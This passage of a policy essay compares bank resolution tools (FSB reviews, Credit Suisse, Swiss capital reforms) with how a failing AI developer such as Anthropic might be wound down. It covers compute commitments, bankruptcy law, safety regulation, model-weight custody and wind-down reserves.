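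If Nordea, a Finnish-based bank with €712 billion in assets, needed as much in public loans, relative to its assets, as Credit Suisse did, the €81 billion fund and the planned addition together would not cover it. In March 2023 Credit Suisse drew CHF 120 billion of public loans beyond those available under existing rules, or about 23% of the CHF 531 billion in assets it had reported for the end of 2022. The same share of Nordea's assets would be about €160 billion. Colliander compares the fund with all of Nordea's assets, which are almost nine times as large, but this exaggerates the gap because customers never withdraw an amount equal to all of a bank's assets.

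For a bank with large flows in foreign currencies, the home country's promise of cash may also depend on a host country's central bank. About half of Nordea's reserve of liquid assets is in Nordic currencies other than the euro, and the ECB cannot create Swedish, Danish or Norwegian money. The FSB pointed out the currency risk for such banks but did not include it in the grades.

China's weaknesses were broader. It was materially non-compliant on the credibility of its funding and the prevention of moral hazard, though largely compliant on recovering public losses, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). Its deposit insurance and financial stability funds were both below their target sizes. The central bank can in principle lend to the deposit insurance fund, but the authorities had not finished working out how.

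Switzerland's low grade is harder to excuse because the country had been through the Credit Suisse rescue. The FSB's *Peer review of Switzerland* (2024) urged the authorities to take every step needed to make the backstop permanent. The government had proposed writing it into the Banking Act, but more than three years after the rescue, the FSB still rated the country's arrangements materially non-compliant.

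Soledad Núñez, the deputy governor of the Bank of Spain who led the 2026 review, said that further work was urgently needed. The United States earned full marks for a Title II fund that no one has ever used, so the grade measures whether the money would be available, not whether officials would choose resolution.

### More than one way to resolve a bank

FINMA had no plan for selling Credit Suisse through a resolution. In November 2025 the FSB published a paper on transfer tools, which are powers to move a failing bank, or parts of it, to a buyer or a bridge institution. According to Regulation Asia, the paper describes how authorities prepare such transfers, with a case study from Malaysia, and discusses the continuing difficulties of making them across borders.

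Popular, Sberbank Europe's subsidiaries and SVB all ended with a transfer, so this preparation is likely to be useful for medium-sized banks, but it may be less useful for the largest. G-SIBs could already be too large to take on another bank's assets, according to *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025). Each rescue by merger also leaves fewer potential buyers and one bigger bank, as happened in Switzerland when UBS took over Credit Suisse. For a very large bank, planners can look for buyers for separate businesses, or use a bridge institution to gain time.

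A bail-in therefore has to remain an option. The FSB's task force on carrying one out deals with legal problems such as the untested American securities exemption that Credit Suisse would have needed. If resolution authorities and securities regulators agreed beforehand on which exemption applies and what financial statements investors must receive, they would not have to settle these questions in the final days. But the task force cannot change national securities laws or bind the courts that interpret them.

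The FSB also wants authorities to be able to act sooner. Its 2024 review of Switzerland recommended considering whether the Banking Act was clear and flexible enough for FINMA to intervene when a bank was likely to become unviable. It also advised FINMA to use a broad set of forward-looking indicators, since capital ratios alone had given little warning at Credit Suisse.

### Hosts outside the group, and a yearly check

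The rescue of Credit Suisse also affected countries outside the bank's crisis management group (CMG). The FSB gave new advice on keeping such countries informed. It also asked the Swiss authorities to assess whether they dealt adequately with host authorities, including those outside the core CMG, and whether they needed cross-border drills.

Advice of this kind is easy to give, but a host authority can't be sure the home authority will follow it during a crisis. A drill is more useful than a contact list because it can expose missing translations, time-zone problems and officials who lack the power to decide.

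The tenth round of the FSB's Resolvability Assessment Process covered 29 G-SIBs. The FSB found continued progress in operational planning and crisis preparedness, but funding and cross-border bail-in, two of the main uncertainties in the Credit Suisse plan, remained difficult. The FSB planned to follow its review of backstops with a paper on practical ways to fund a resolution, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB 2025 resolution report*.

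### Swiss capital rules for foreign subsidiaries

Switzerland's most disputed reform concerns the parent bank's capital. Credit Suisse's parent bank owned large foreign subsidiaries, and when their value fell, its own capital fell too. The subsidiaries then became harder to sell or shrink, because a sale below book value would have exposed the loss. FINMA's 2017 concession had reduced the effect on the official capital ratios but had not removed the problem.

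In June 2025, the Swiss government proposed that the parent of a systemically important bank should back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own capital. The rule would mainly affect UBS. Suppose a parent values a foreign subsidiary at 50 in its accounts. If it must set aside capital for only 60% of that value, it has 30 to cover a loss on the subsidiary. If the subsidiary became worthless, the other 20 would come out of the capital that supports the parent's remaining business. If the parent had set aside the full 50, its capital ratio would not fall, and it could sell the subsidiary in a crisis even at a very low price.

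The government estimated that UBS's parent bank would need more than $20 billion of additional core capital, phased in over several years. UBS objected that the requirement was disproportionate and would disadvantage it against foreign rivals. In December 2025 a group of Swiss lawmakers suggested a compromise that would let AT1 bonds cover up to half the amount. This would be cheaper for UBS. But a court had revoked the write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds only two months earlier, so it was uncertain how reliably such bonds would absorb losses in Switzerland.

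The proposal needed an act of Parliament, which opponents could put to a referendum. Its main attraction is that the capital is already there when a crisis begins, so it does not depend on a decision made over a weekend. But more capital at the parent might not have stopped Credit Suisse's customers from leaving.

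## 2023 to 2026: what an AI developer consists of, and which rules would govern its failure

Planning for a bank's resolution begins with an inventory of its companies, debts, contracts and essential services. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published much of this information about itself in autumn 2026, before it first sold shares to the public. Its filings show in fair detail what authorities would face if a large AI developer failed.

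### Who controls Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the parent is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Several groups share control:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.
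- A company that belongs to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.
- Public shareholders have one vote per share.
- Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

Employees also receive shares that let them vote on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

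An insolvency could end the trust's power over the company, because that power comes from a special class of shares. An American reorganisation often cancels an insolvent company's shares and gives new ones to its creditors. Unless the court-approved plan preserved the trust's rights, the trust would lose its influence just when the model weights were for sale.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

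Anthropic rents most of the computers that train and run its models. In November 2026 it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic would have to pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion even if it did not use their computers (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), though it pays only as they deliver the capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) describes two other large arrangements.

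| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | As above |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | As above |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Computing power through 2029 |
| Partners in Anthropic's own data-centre programme | $125.2 billion | Rent over five-year leases, excluding interest |

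In Anthropic's own programme, other companies would secure the land and power and manage the data centres.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its products. If Anthropic failed, one of them could be a major creditor, a likely buyer of the business and the operator of the machines that hold the weights. An authority would have to manage that conflict of interest from the first day.

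Broadcom, a chip company, is both a supplier and a lender to Anthropic. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the balance every quarter, so $100 of unpaid rent would become about $156 after five years. Debt issued during what the contract calls a breach period carries 13% interest, which would turn $100 into about $190 over the same period.

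Anthropic's failure would also hurt companies that build data centres. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The builders can finance this capacity because Anthropic has promised to pay for it. If Anthropic stopped paying, they and their lenders would have to find other tenants, perhaps while demand for computing power was falling.

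Outsiders would struggle to map these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of them named by both sides. The prospectus does not name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the contracts it published, including many prices. An authority could not plan a wind-down from public documents and would need the power to demand the unredacted contracts.

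### How long the money would last

Anthropic is not close to running out of money. Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion in October 2026, before the share sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The loss was due mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

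The risk arises because Anthropic has committed to pay far more than its customers have committed to pay it. It owes $70.7 billion under its purchase commitments and leases in the year from 30 September 2026, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, though it has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

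If every customer left at once and Anthropic had no costs except these obligations, its $131 billion would cover the first year and about six months of the next period, when payments average roughly $117 billion a year. Even this extreme case would unfold far more slowly than the run on Silicon Valley Bank. A developer with less cash would have less time. Anthropic could also lose some of its funding when it most needed it, because Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

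Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. This lowers the risk for one company, but it does not help if demand falls below that scenario or if a safety problem forces the company to withdraw its main model.

### Weights, staff and customer data

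Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips and sells it through the three largest cloud platforms. Copies of the weights are therefore probably in several companies' data centres. Encryption may prevent those companies from using the copies, but an authority would still have to know where each copy was and who could decrypt it.

The people who guard the weights and test the models for dangerous behaviour could be the hardest part of the company to preserve. Rivals could easily hire them, and shares in a failing company would give them little reason to stay. Anthropic's new employee voting shares disappear if the holder joins a competitor, but they have no financial value. A court-appointed official who wanted to keep the weights secure would immediately need money for salaries, as Lehman's London administrators did.

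Safety staff also rely on the developer's models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the engineers investigating it might have to work without their main tool and check code that the same model had written.

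Customer data would be another contested asset. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, more than two dozen American states sued to stop it from selling its customers' genetic data without their consent. The court appointed an independent privacy expert and eventually approved a sale to a non-profit controlled by the company's founder. An AI developer could hold business documents, code and private conversations from many countries, each with its own privacy law.

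### Customers and governments that depend on it

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 above $10 million. Revenue from existing customers had grown about ninefold in a year. Many other organisations use Claude through a cloud company, so Anthropic's customer list may not identify everyone who would need help if it failed.

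A customer that can cancel its contract at short notice may still be unable to switch quickly. A hospital, for example, might need six months to test a replacement. Under the FSB's test for critical functions, the time customers need to switch matters more than the length of their contracts.

The United States would be the natural home authority if Anthropic failed, but other governments might doubt its neutrality while it was in a dispute with the company. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear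 the case.

Financial regulators have begun to worry about dependence on AI companies. Andrew Bailey, who explained in 2009 why banks need a special regime, is now governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Seers of Reuters, he called its effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system and said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. He also thought the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence across the system.

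According to the FSB, Bailey asked authorities to support safe model releases and asked financial institutions to make sure that critical suppliers were resilient. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also wanted companies to prepare for several firms to fail at the same time, or for a technology they share to fail. Such preparation would help a bank survive the loss of its AI supplier, but somebody would still have to deal with the failed supplier.

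### Bankruptcy in the United States

No American authority has resolution powers over an AI developer. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act covers only financial companies, so a developer would normally use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, the ordinary procedure for reorganising a company. Managers usually stay in charge, and the company can file before it runs out of cash. Chapter 11 would give a developer several useful protections:

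- The automatic stay holds off creditors.
- Suppliers generally cannot end a contract just because their customer has filed for bankruptcy, but the customer must pay for what they deliver afterwards.
- The court can let the company borrow new money that ranks ahead of older debts.
- The company can reject contracts it no longer wants, and the other party then has a claim for damages.
- The company can sell its business free of most old debts if the court approves.

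The power to reject contracts would matter most to a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay 10 a year for computing power and rejects the contract with five years left. The supplier finds another customer at 6 a year, so it loses 4 a year and claims 20 for the five years. If ordinary creditors recover a quarter of their claims, the supplier receives 5.

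WeWork's bankruptcy shows how a company can shed long-term commitments and survive. WeWork rented offices on long leases and let them to customers on short terms, which is similar to Anthropic's position with computing power. It entered Chapter 11 in November 2023, abandoned or renegotiated many of its leases, and emerged in June 2024 with about $12 billion less in future rent to pay. However, WeWork had time to negotiate, and its most important assets were buildings that nobody could copy.

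Chapter 11 protects a company's value for its creditors. It does not require anyone to lend a developer the money to keep serving hospitals, and it does not test whether a buyer could keep model weights secure. The government could block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, and competition authorities could object to a sale to a rival. It is uncertain how much importance a judge would give to Anthropic's public purpose if the highest bidder had a poor safety record.

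Bankruptcy would not protect a dangerous model from regulators. The automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing health and safety laws, although they cannot use it to collect fines ahead of other creditors. The exception helps only if a law lets the government order the model shut down.

### Recognition in other countries

An American bankruptcy judge can claim authority over a company's assets worldwide, but foreign courts do not have to comply. Some 60 countries, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, have adopted a law based on the UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, which a United Nations commission wrote in 1997. It works in four steps:

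1. The representative of the American bankruptcy applies for recognition to a court in the other country.
2. The court decides where the company has the centre of its main interests. If this is the United States, the American case counts as the main proceeding.
3. Recognition of a main proceeding automatically halts local lawsuits and seizures and stops the company from disposing of local assets.
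4. The court may let the representative take those assets away, provided that local creditors have adequate protection.

This would reduce ring-fencing, but it would take a court hearing in each country. Most EU members have not adopted the Model Law, and the EU's own insolvency regulation applies only to companies whose main interests are in the EU. A court can also refuse anything that is manifestly contrary to its country's public policy.

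The Model Law deals with one company at a time. An AI developer's London subsidiary would usually have its main interests in Britain and could go into a separate British insolvency, as Lehman's main European broker did. The British officials would again owe their duties to that company's creditors. UNCITRAL published a second model law for groups of companies in 2019, but very few countries have adopted it.

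Recognition under the Model Law also covers only insolvency, so a foreign court could not use it to enforce an American order to stop a solvent developer's model. The foreign government would need its own power to stop the model, or the developer would have to comply voluntarily.

### Which safety laws could stop a model

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving an authority such a power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets the Commission enforce these rules from August 2026.

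Under these powers, the Commission could keep a model off the European market, but it could not order a company to stop running it in California.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report these incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let it shut a model down.

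Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to write a plan for its own insolvency or for shutting down a model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and fully, to describe in writing the conditions for doing so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This last requirement addressed the conflict that arises when a system is both dangerous and needed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

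At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord's commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The announced steps do not include a wind-down plan, though an auditor could reasonably ask for one.

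In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. This power would determine whether a model may run, but an authority winding down the developer would still need arrangements for the weights, the staff and the customers.

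EconoTimes reports that Californian non-profits have sued five groups of AI developers to stop them from developing or deploying more capable systems. If the non-profits won, a judge could restrict several developers at once before any public authority had prepared for the consequences.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments should regulate the largest AI developers as companies instead of setting rules for each model. The rules would apply to a company based on a characteristic such as its spending on AI research. They could cover risks that arise before a model goes on sale, such as those from poor security or from models the company uses only internally.

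Their approach resembles bank supervision, and a living will would fit it. A plan for winding down a developer has to cover its debts, staff, suppliers and every copy of its weights, which an assessment of a single model would not do. Deciding which companies to include is difficult, because a small developer with a powerful model could fall below a spending threshold.

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled partly on the FSB. With support from national regulators, the board would try to prevent AI from destabilising the world and would respond to crises. The proposal is useful for bringing governments together, but the FSB's experience suggests that the board would also need a specific standard and a standing group for each large developer.

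Whether an AI company might be "too big to fail" became a political issue in November 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee financing for chips, then said the company was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

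Sacks's argument is strongest when one company fails because of its own mistakes. It is weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, since the remaining developers would also be short of money and might not want the failed company's customers. Investors might still expect a rescue, as many of Lehman's leaders did.

### Proposals for stopping a model or closing a developer

Other proposals deal with an unsafe model. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes responses ranging from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. It advises developers to keep control over access to their models, maintain response teams and plans, and agree with business customers in advance that these measures are allowed. The framework resembles a living will for a safety shutdown, but it does not cover the company's debts.

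*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once adequate safeguards were in place. This would reduce the fear that rivals will take advantage of a pause, although an agreement between competitors to stop work could conflict with competition law.

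A developer could also close voluntarily. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a limited version of this idea. It said OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and help it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The argument for closing is that it removes one competitor from a dangerous race and gives governments and the public a warning they can believe, because the developer gives up its business to make it. However, less careful rivals could hire the staff and take over the customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company will not slow down alone.

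Long-term contracts make voluntary closure even harder. A developer with Anthropic's commitments would still owe its suppliers the agreed minimum payments after it stopped earning revenue, and could soon become insolvent. Its creditors might then ask a bankruptcy court to sell its model weights, including those of the model it had shut itself down to keep out of use.

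## If an AI developer runs out of money: applying the bank tools

An AI developer that cannot pay its debts could use Chapter 11 like any other American company. Governments would need a good reason to build anything more elaborate, because a special regime takes years to prepare and may lead investors to expect a rescue.

No leading AI developer appears close to failing, but OpenAI shows how quickly the outlook can change. Its revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026 and then levelled off, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, the $130 billion would last almost three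 years if OpenAI could spend all of it. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation.

### The case for ordinary bankruptcy

An AI developer has no depositors who could start a run. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, so if they lose confidence, it loses future income but doesn't have to return money it has already lent out, as a bank would. Its managers would probably have months to raise capital, find a buyer or prepare a court filing.

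Many customers can also switch to other models. Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that companies were weighing cheaper models in mid-2026. One chief executive told Axios that some open-source models were just as good.

David Sacks's prediction that rivals would replace a failed developer (reported by WMBD Radio) rests on a similar argument. But his November 2025 promise of no federal bailout may not bind the government. By June 2026, Sacks had left his post as AI adviser and President Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, an idea Sacks opposed (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

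Some American organisations prefer bankruptcy because they object to public support for investors. *No More Bailouts*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, calls on Congress to require bankruptcy for failing AI firms and their creditors, without public money. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. They are right that investors should bear the losses, but an authority can let shareholders and lenders lose everything and still keep a service running while its customers move to other providers.

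### What bankruptcy could leave out

Under Chapter 11, nobody has a duty to look after customers that cannot switch quickly. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, customers with an alternative would probably leave first. Those that stayed would be the most dependent on the service, and their payments might not cover the cost of running it.

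Somebody would also have to guard the model weights after the developer stopped paying salaries. *Proof of Retention* estimates that storing one model's weights costs a few hundred dollars a year, but keeping thieves out takes skilled staff and secure computers. Creditors also have an interest in paying for this security, because American law protects weights mainly as trade secrets. The law firm Baker Donelson warns in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that a company that has cut its security spending may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its weights secret.

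A failure could also spread through suppliers and lenders. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a very pessimistic study of the cloud company Oracle, estimates that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion in committed future revenue, or roughly $300 billion, depends on OpenAI. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments in which one failure can expose lenders and insurers to losses.

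The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that large technology companies will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and that their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

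So far, markets have absorbed large losses. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026, but the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. A special regime for developers would not rescue their suppliers, because Oracle could lose OpenAI's payments whichever procedure OpenAI went through. The financial exposure is mainly a reason to supervise the lenders. The better reasons for a special regime, though only a narrow one, are that customers depend on the developer and that its model weights could be left unguarded.

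### Is any developer too big to fail?

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008, defined a too-big-to-fail firm as one whose sudden liquidation would severely damage the economy because of its size, complexity, connections and critical functions. In *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?*, Phoebe Zhang applied similar tests to AI companies using 2025 figures. She found them large and closely connected but not yet critical, because most business trials of AI had not moved beyond testing. That finding is probably out of date, since Anthropic alone had many large business customers by September 2026.

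Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from looking too big to fail even if no rescue comes. Investors are more willing to fund a company that they expect the government to save, and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested in a November 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to step in.

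AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, through tax credits, direct investments and support for data centres. This stretches the meaning of "bailout", because the support also goes to firms that are not failing, but it gives the government a stake in the industry's survival.

Leicht considers a bailout unlikely. AI developers employ few people compared with the carmakers the US government rescued in 2008–09, other firms could reuse the data centres, and voters dislike AI. But he also finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed, which weakens Sacks's prediction that rivals would step in.

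Sacks's promise would be easier to keep if the government could protect dependent customers without saving the company. Otherwise officials might have to choose between rescuing the company and letting its customers abruptly lose service.

### Deciding what to keep running

An authority would start by mapping the developer's critical services, using the FSB's test of harm, substitutes and switching time. A bank's critical functions, such as payments, are familiar, and supervisors already collect data on them. But an AI developer may not know what its customers use a model for. The same model can sort a hospital's test results and write a shop's product descriptions. Customers with critical uses could register them in advance and estimate how long they would need to switch.

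The map would also show which activities could stop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. An authority that halted the research would need about a fifth of the combined amount, if the developer could get out of its other computing contracts.

### Suppliers and staff who might leave

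Chapter 11 may protect a company less against a supplier that can leave for any reason than against one that leaves because of the bankruptcy. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing about its agreements to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX develops its own AI models, so it might want the computers back. If it gave notice on the day Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, the supply could end halfway through a six-month wind-down unless the court intervened.

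A bankrupt company often needs the owner's consent to transfer licences for data, software or another company's model to a buyer, according to Baker Donelson. Some federal courts, including those in California, require that consent even if the company only wants to keep the licences for its own use.

A developer would need supplier terms like those in JPMorganChase's living will, plus a promise of enough computing power for six months at an agreed price. Suppliers would want proof that someone could pay.

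Staff are harder to secure, because no contract can force an engineer to stay. The developer could put retention pay for essential staff into a trust that pays out at the end of the wind-down. It should do this early, because American bankruptcy law tightly restricts retention bonuses for senior managers once a case has begun. Rivals could still offer more, so a realistic plan would try to keep only a small team that can run the service and guard the weights.

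### A bridge company for the model

If no buyer was ready, an authority could set up a bridge institution to take over the weights, the customers, and the essential staff and computing contracts. The debts and the leases on unfinished data centres would stay with the old company. A bankruptcy court could approve a sale with much the same effect, but somebody would have to create and fund the buyer. An authority would need new legislation to make the transfer over a weekend without a court hearing, and recognition abroad to move contracts that foreign subsidiaries had signed.

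A bank's bridge institution starts with loans that earn interest, and depositors may return once they feel safe. A developer's bridge company would have a product that loses value whenever a competitor releases a better model, and it could hardly afford to train a successor. The bridge company would therefore suit a wind-down lasting several months, with a closing date that customers knew from the first day.

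New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes turning systemically important institutions that fail into public utilities at the industry's expense. A permanent AI utility would have to keep paying for new models or let its existing ones become obsolete, which is a much larger commitment than giving customers time to leave.

Customers could also protect themselves through escrow, in which a neutral custodian holds the weights and releases them if the developer fails. Baker Donelson reports that escrow is becoming more popular. But giving many customers copies of a powerful model would increase the risk of theft. A custodian that released the weights only to the bridge company would be safer.

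### Convertible debt

Of the bank tools, bail-in probably transfers least well. A developer's largest obligations may be future payments for computing power, and Chapter 11 already lets it reject those contracts. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, but these are now turning into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Notes that convert when a company succeeds can no longer absorb losses as debt if it later fails. Debt meant to absorb losses would have to convert when cash ran low.

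Even then, the conversion would not bring in money for salaries. Suppliers could help more by agreeing in advance to accept notes instead of cash for part of their bills during a wind-down, as Broadcom does for Anthropic's rent. They would probably ask for high interest and a priority claim on the proceeds of any sale.

### A reserve for six months

Suppose a developer has revenue of $1.2 billion a month when its wind-down begins, about a fifth of Anthropic's monthly average in the third quarter of 2026. It stops its research but still spends $0.9 billion a month on serving customers and guarding the weights. Revenue falls by 20% each month as customers leave. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars.

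| Month | Receipts | Costs | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.90 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 | −0.47 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.90 | −0.97 |

Total receipts follow from a standard formula, where R is the first month's revenue, d is the monthly rate of decline and n is the number of months:

receipts = R × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) ÷ d

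In this example, income totals 4.43 and costs total 5.40, so the developer needs a reserve of about 0.97. Without one, it would still look healthy after two months but would run out of cash in the fourth month. By then, most of the remaining customers would be those least able to leave.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Receipts | Cash costs | Reserve needed |
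|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.43 | 5.40 | 0.97 |
| Revenue falls by 30% a month | 3.53 | 5.40 | 1.87 |
| Creditors take the surplus from the first two months | 4.07 | 5.40 | 1.33 |
| Suppliers accept notes for 0.15 a month | 4.43 | 4.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 of the monthly cost falls in line with revenue | 4.43 | 4.48 | 0.05 |
| The wind-down lasts 13 months | 5.67 | 11.70 | 6.03 |

Flexible computing contracts could almost eliminate the need for a reserve, while a long delay would multiply the amount required. Retention bonuses averaging $1 million for 300 people would add $300 million.

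### Who would provide the cash

Before it got into trouble, the developer could set the money aside in a trust that holds government bonds. A reserve of $0.97 billion equals about 24 days of the hypothetical company's initial revenue. The trust would have to protect the money from creditors, and from managers who wanted to spend it on another attempt to save the company.

The industry could also share the cost. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. Its model is the American associations through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer. A similar fund could pay for continuity, but it might have only five or six large members, and they could all run short of money if demand for AI collapsed.

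A public loan should be the last resort. Central banks lend to banks against loans and bonds that they can value. A government that lent to a developer might have to accept model weights as security, and these could become almost worthless if a rival released a better model. To avoid the kind of bailout that Sacks ruled out, the government should insist on priority over older debts and limit the loan to the cost of critical services.

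### Selling the weights to a rival

A sale could end the wind-down early. The buyer would need enough computing power to run the model and enough skilled staff to secure it, so most candidates would be other developers and large cloud companies. Anthropic's directors must consider the company's public purpose as well as the price, so before a bankruptcy they could turn down a careless buyer. In bankruptcy, creditors would have more influence.

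The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review a foreign purchase, even one arranged by a bankruptcy court. The review and investigation can take 90 days, and the President then has 15 days to decide. Britain can also screen sales of AI companies and assets on security grounds. If the hypothetical developer had to keep its service running for three extra months because of these reviews, the reserve would have to rise from $0.97 billion to about $2.9 billion. Planners could reduce the delay by asking the reviewers in advance what kinds of buyer they might accept.

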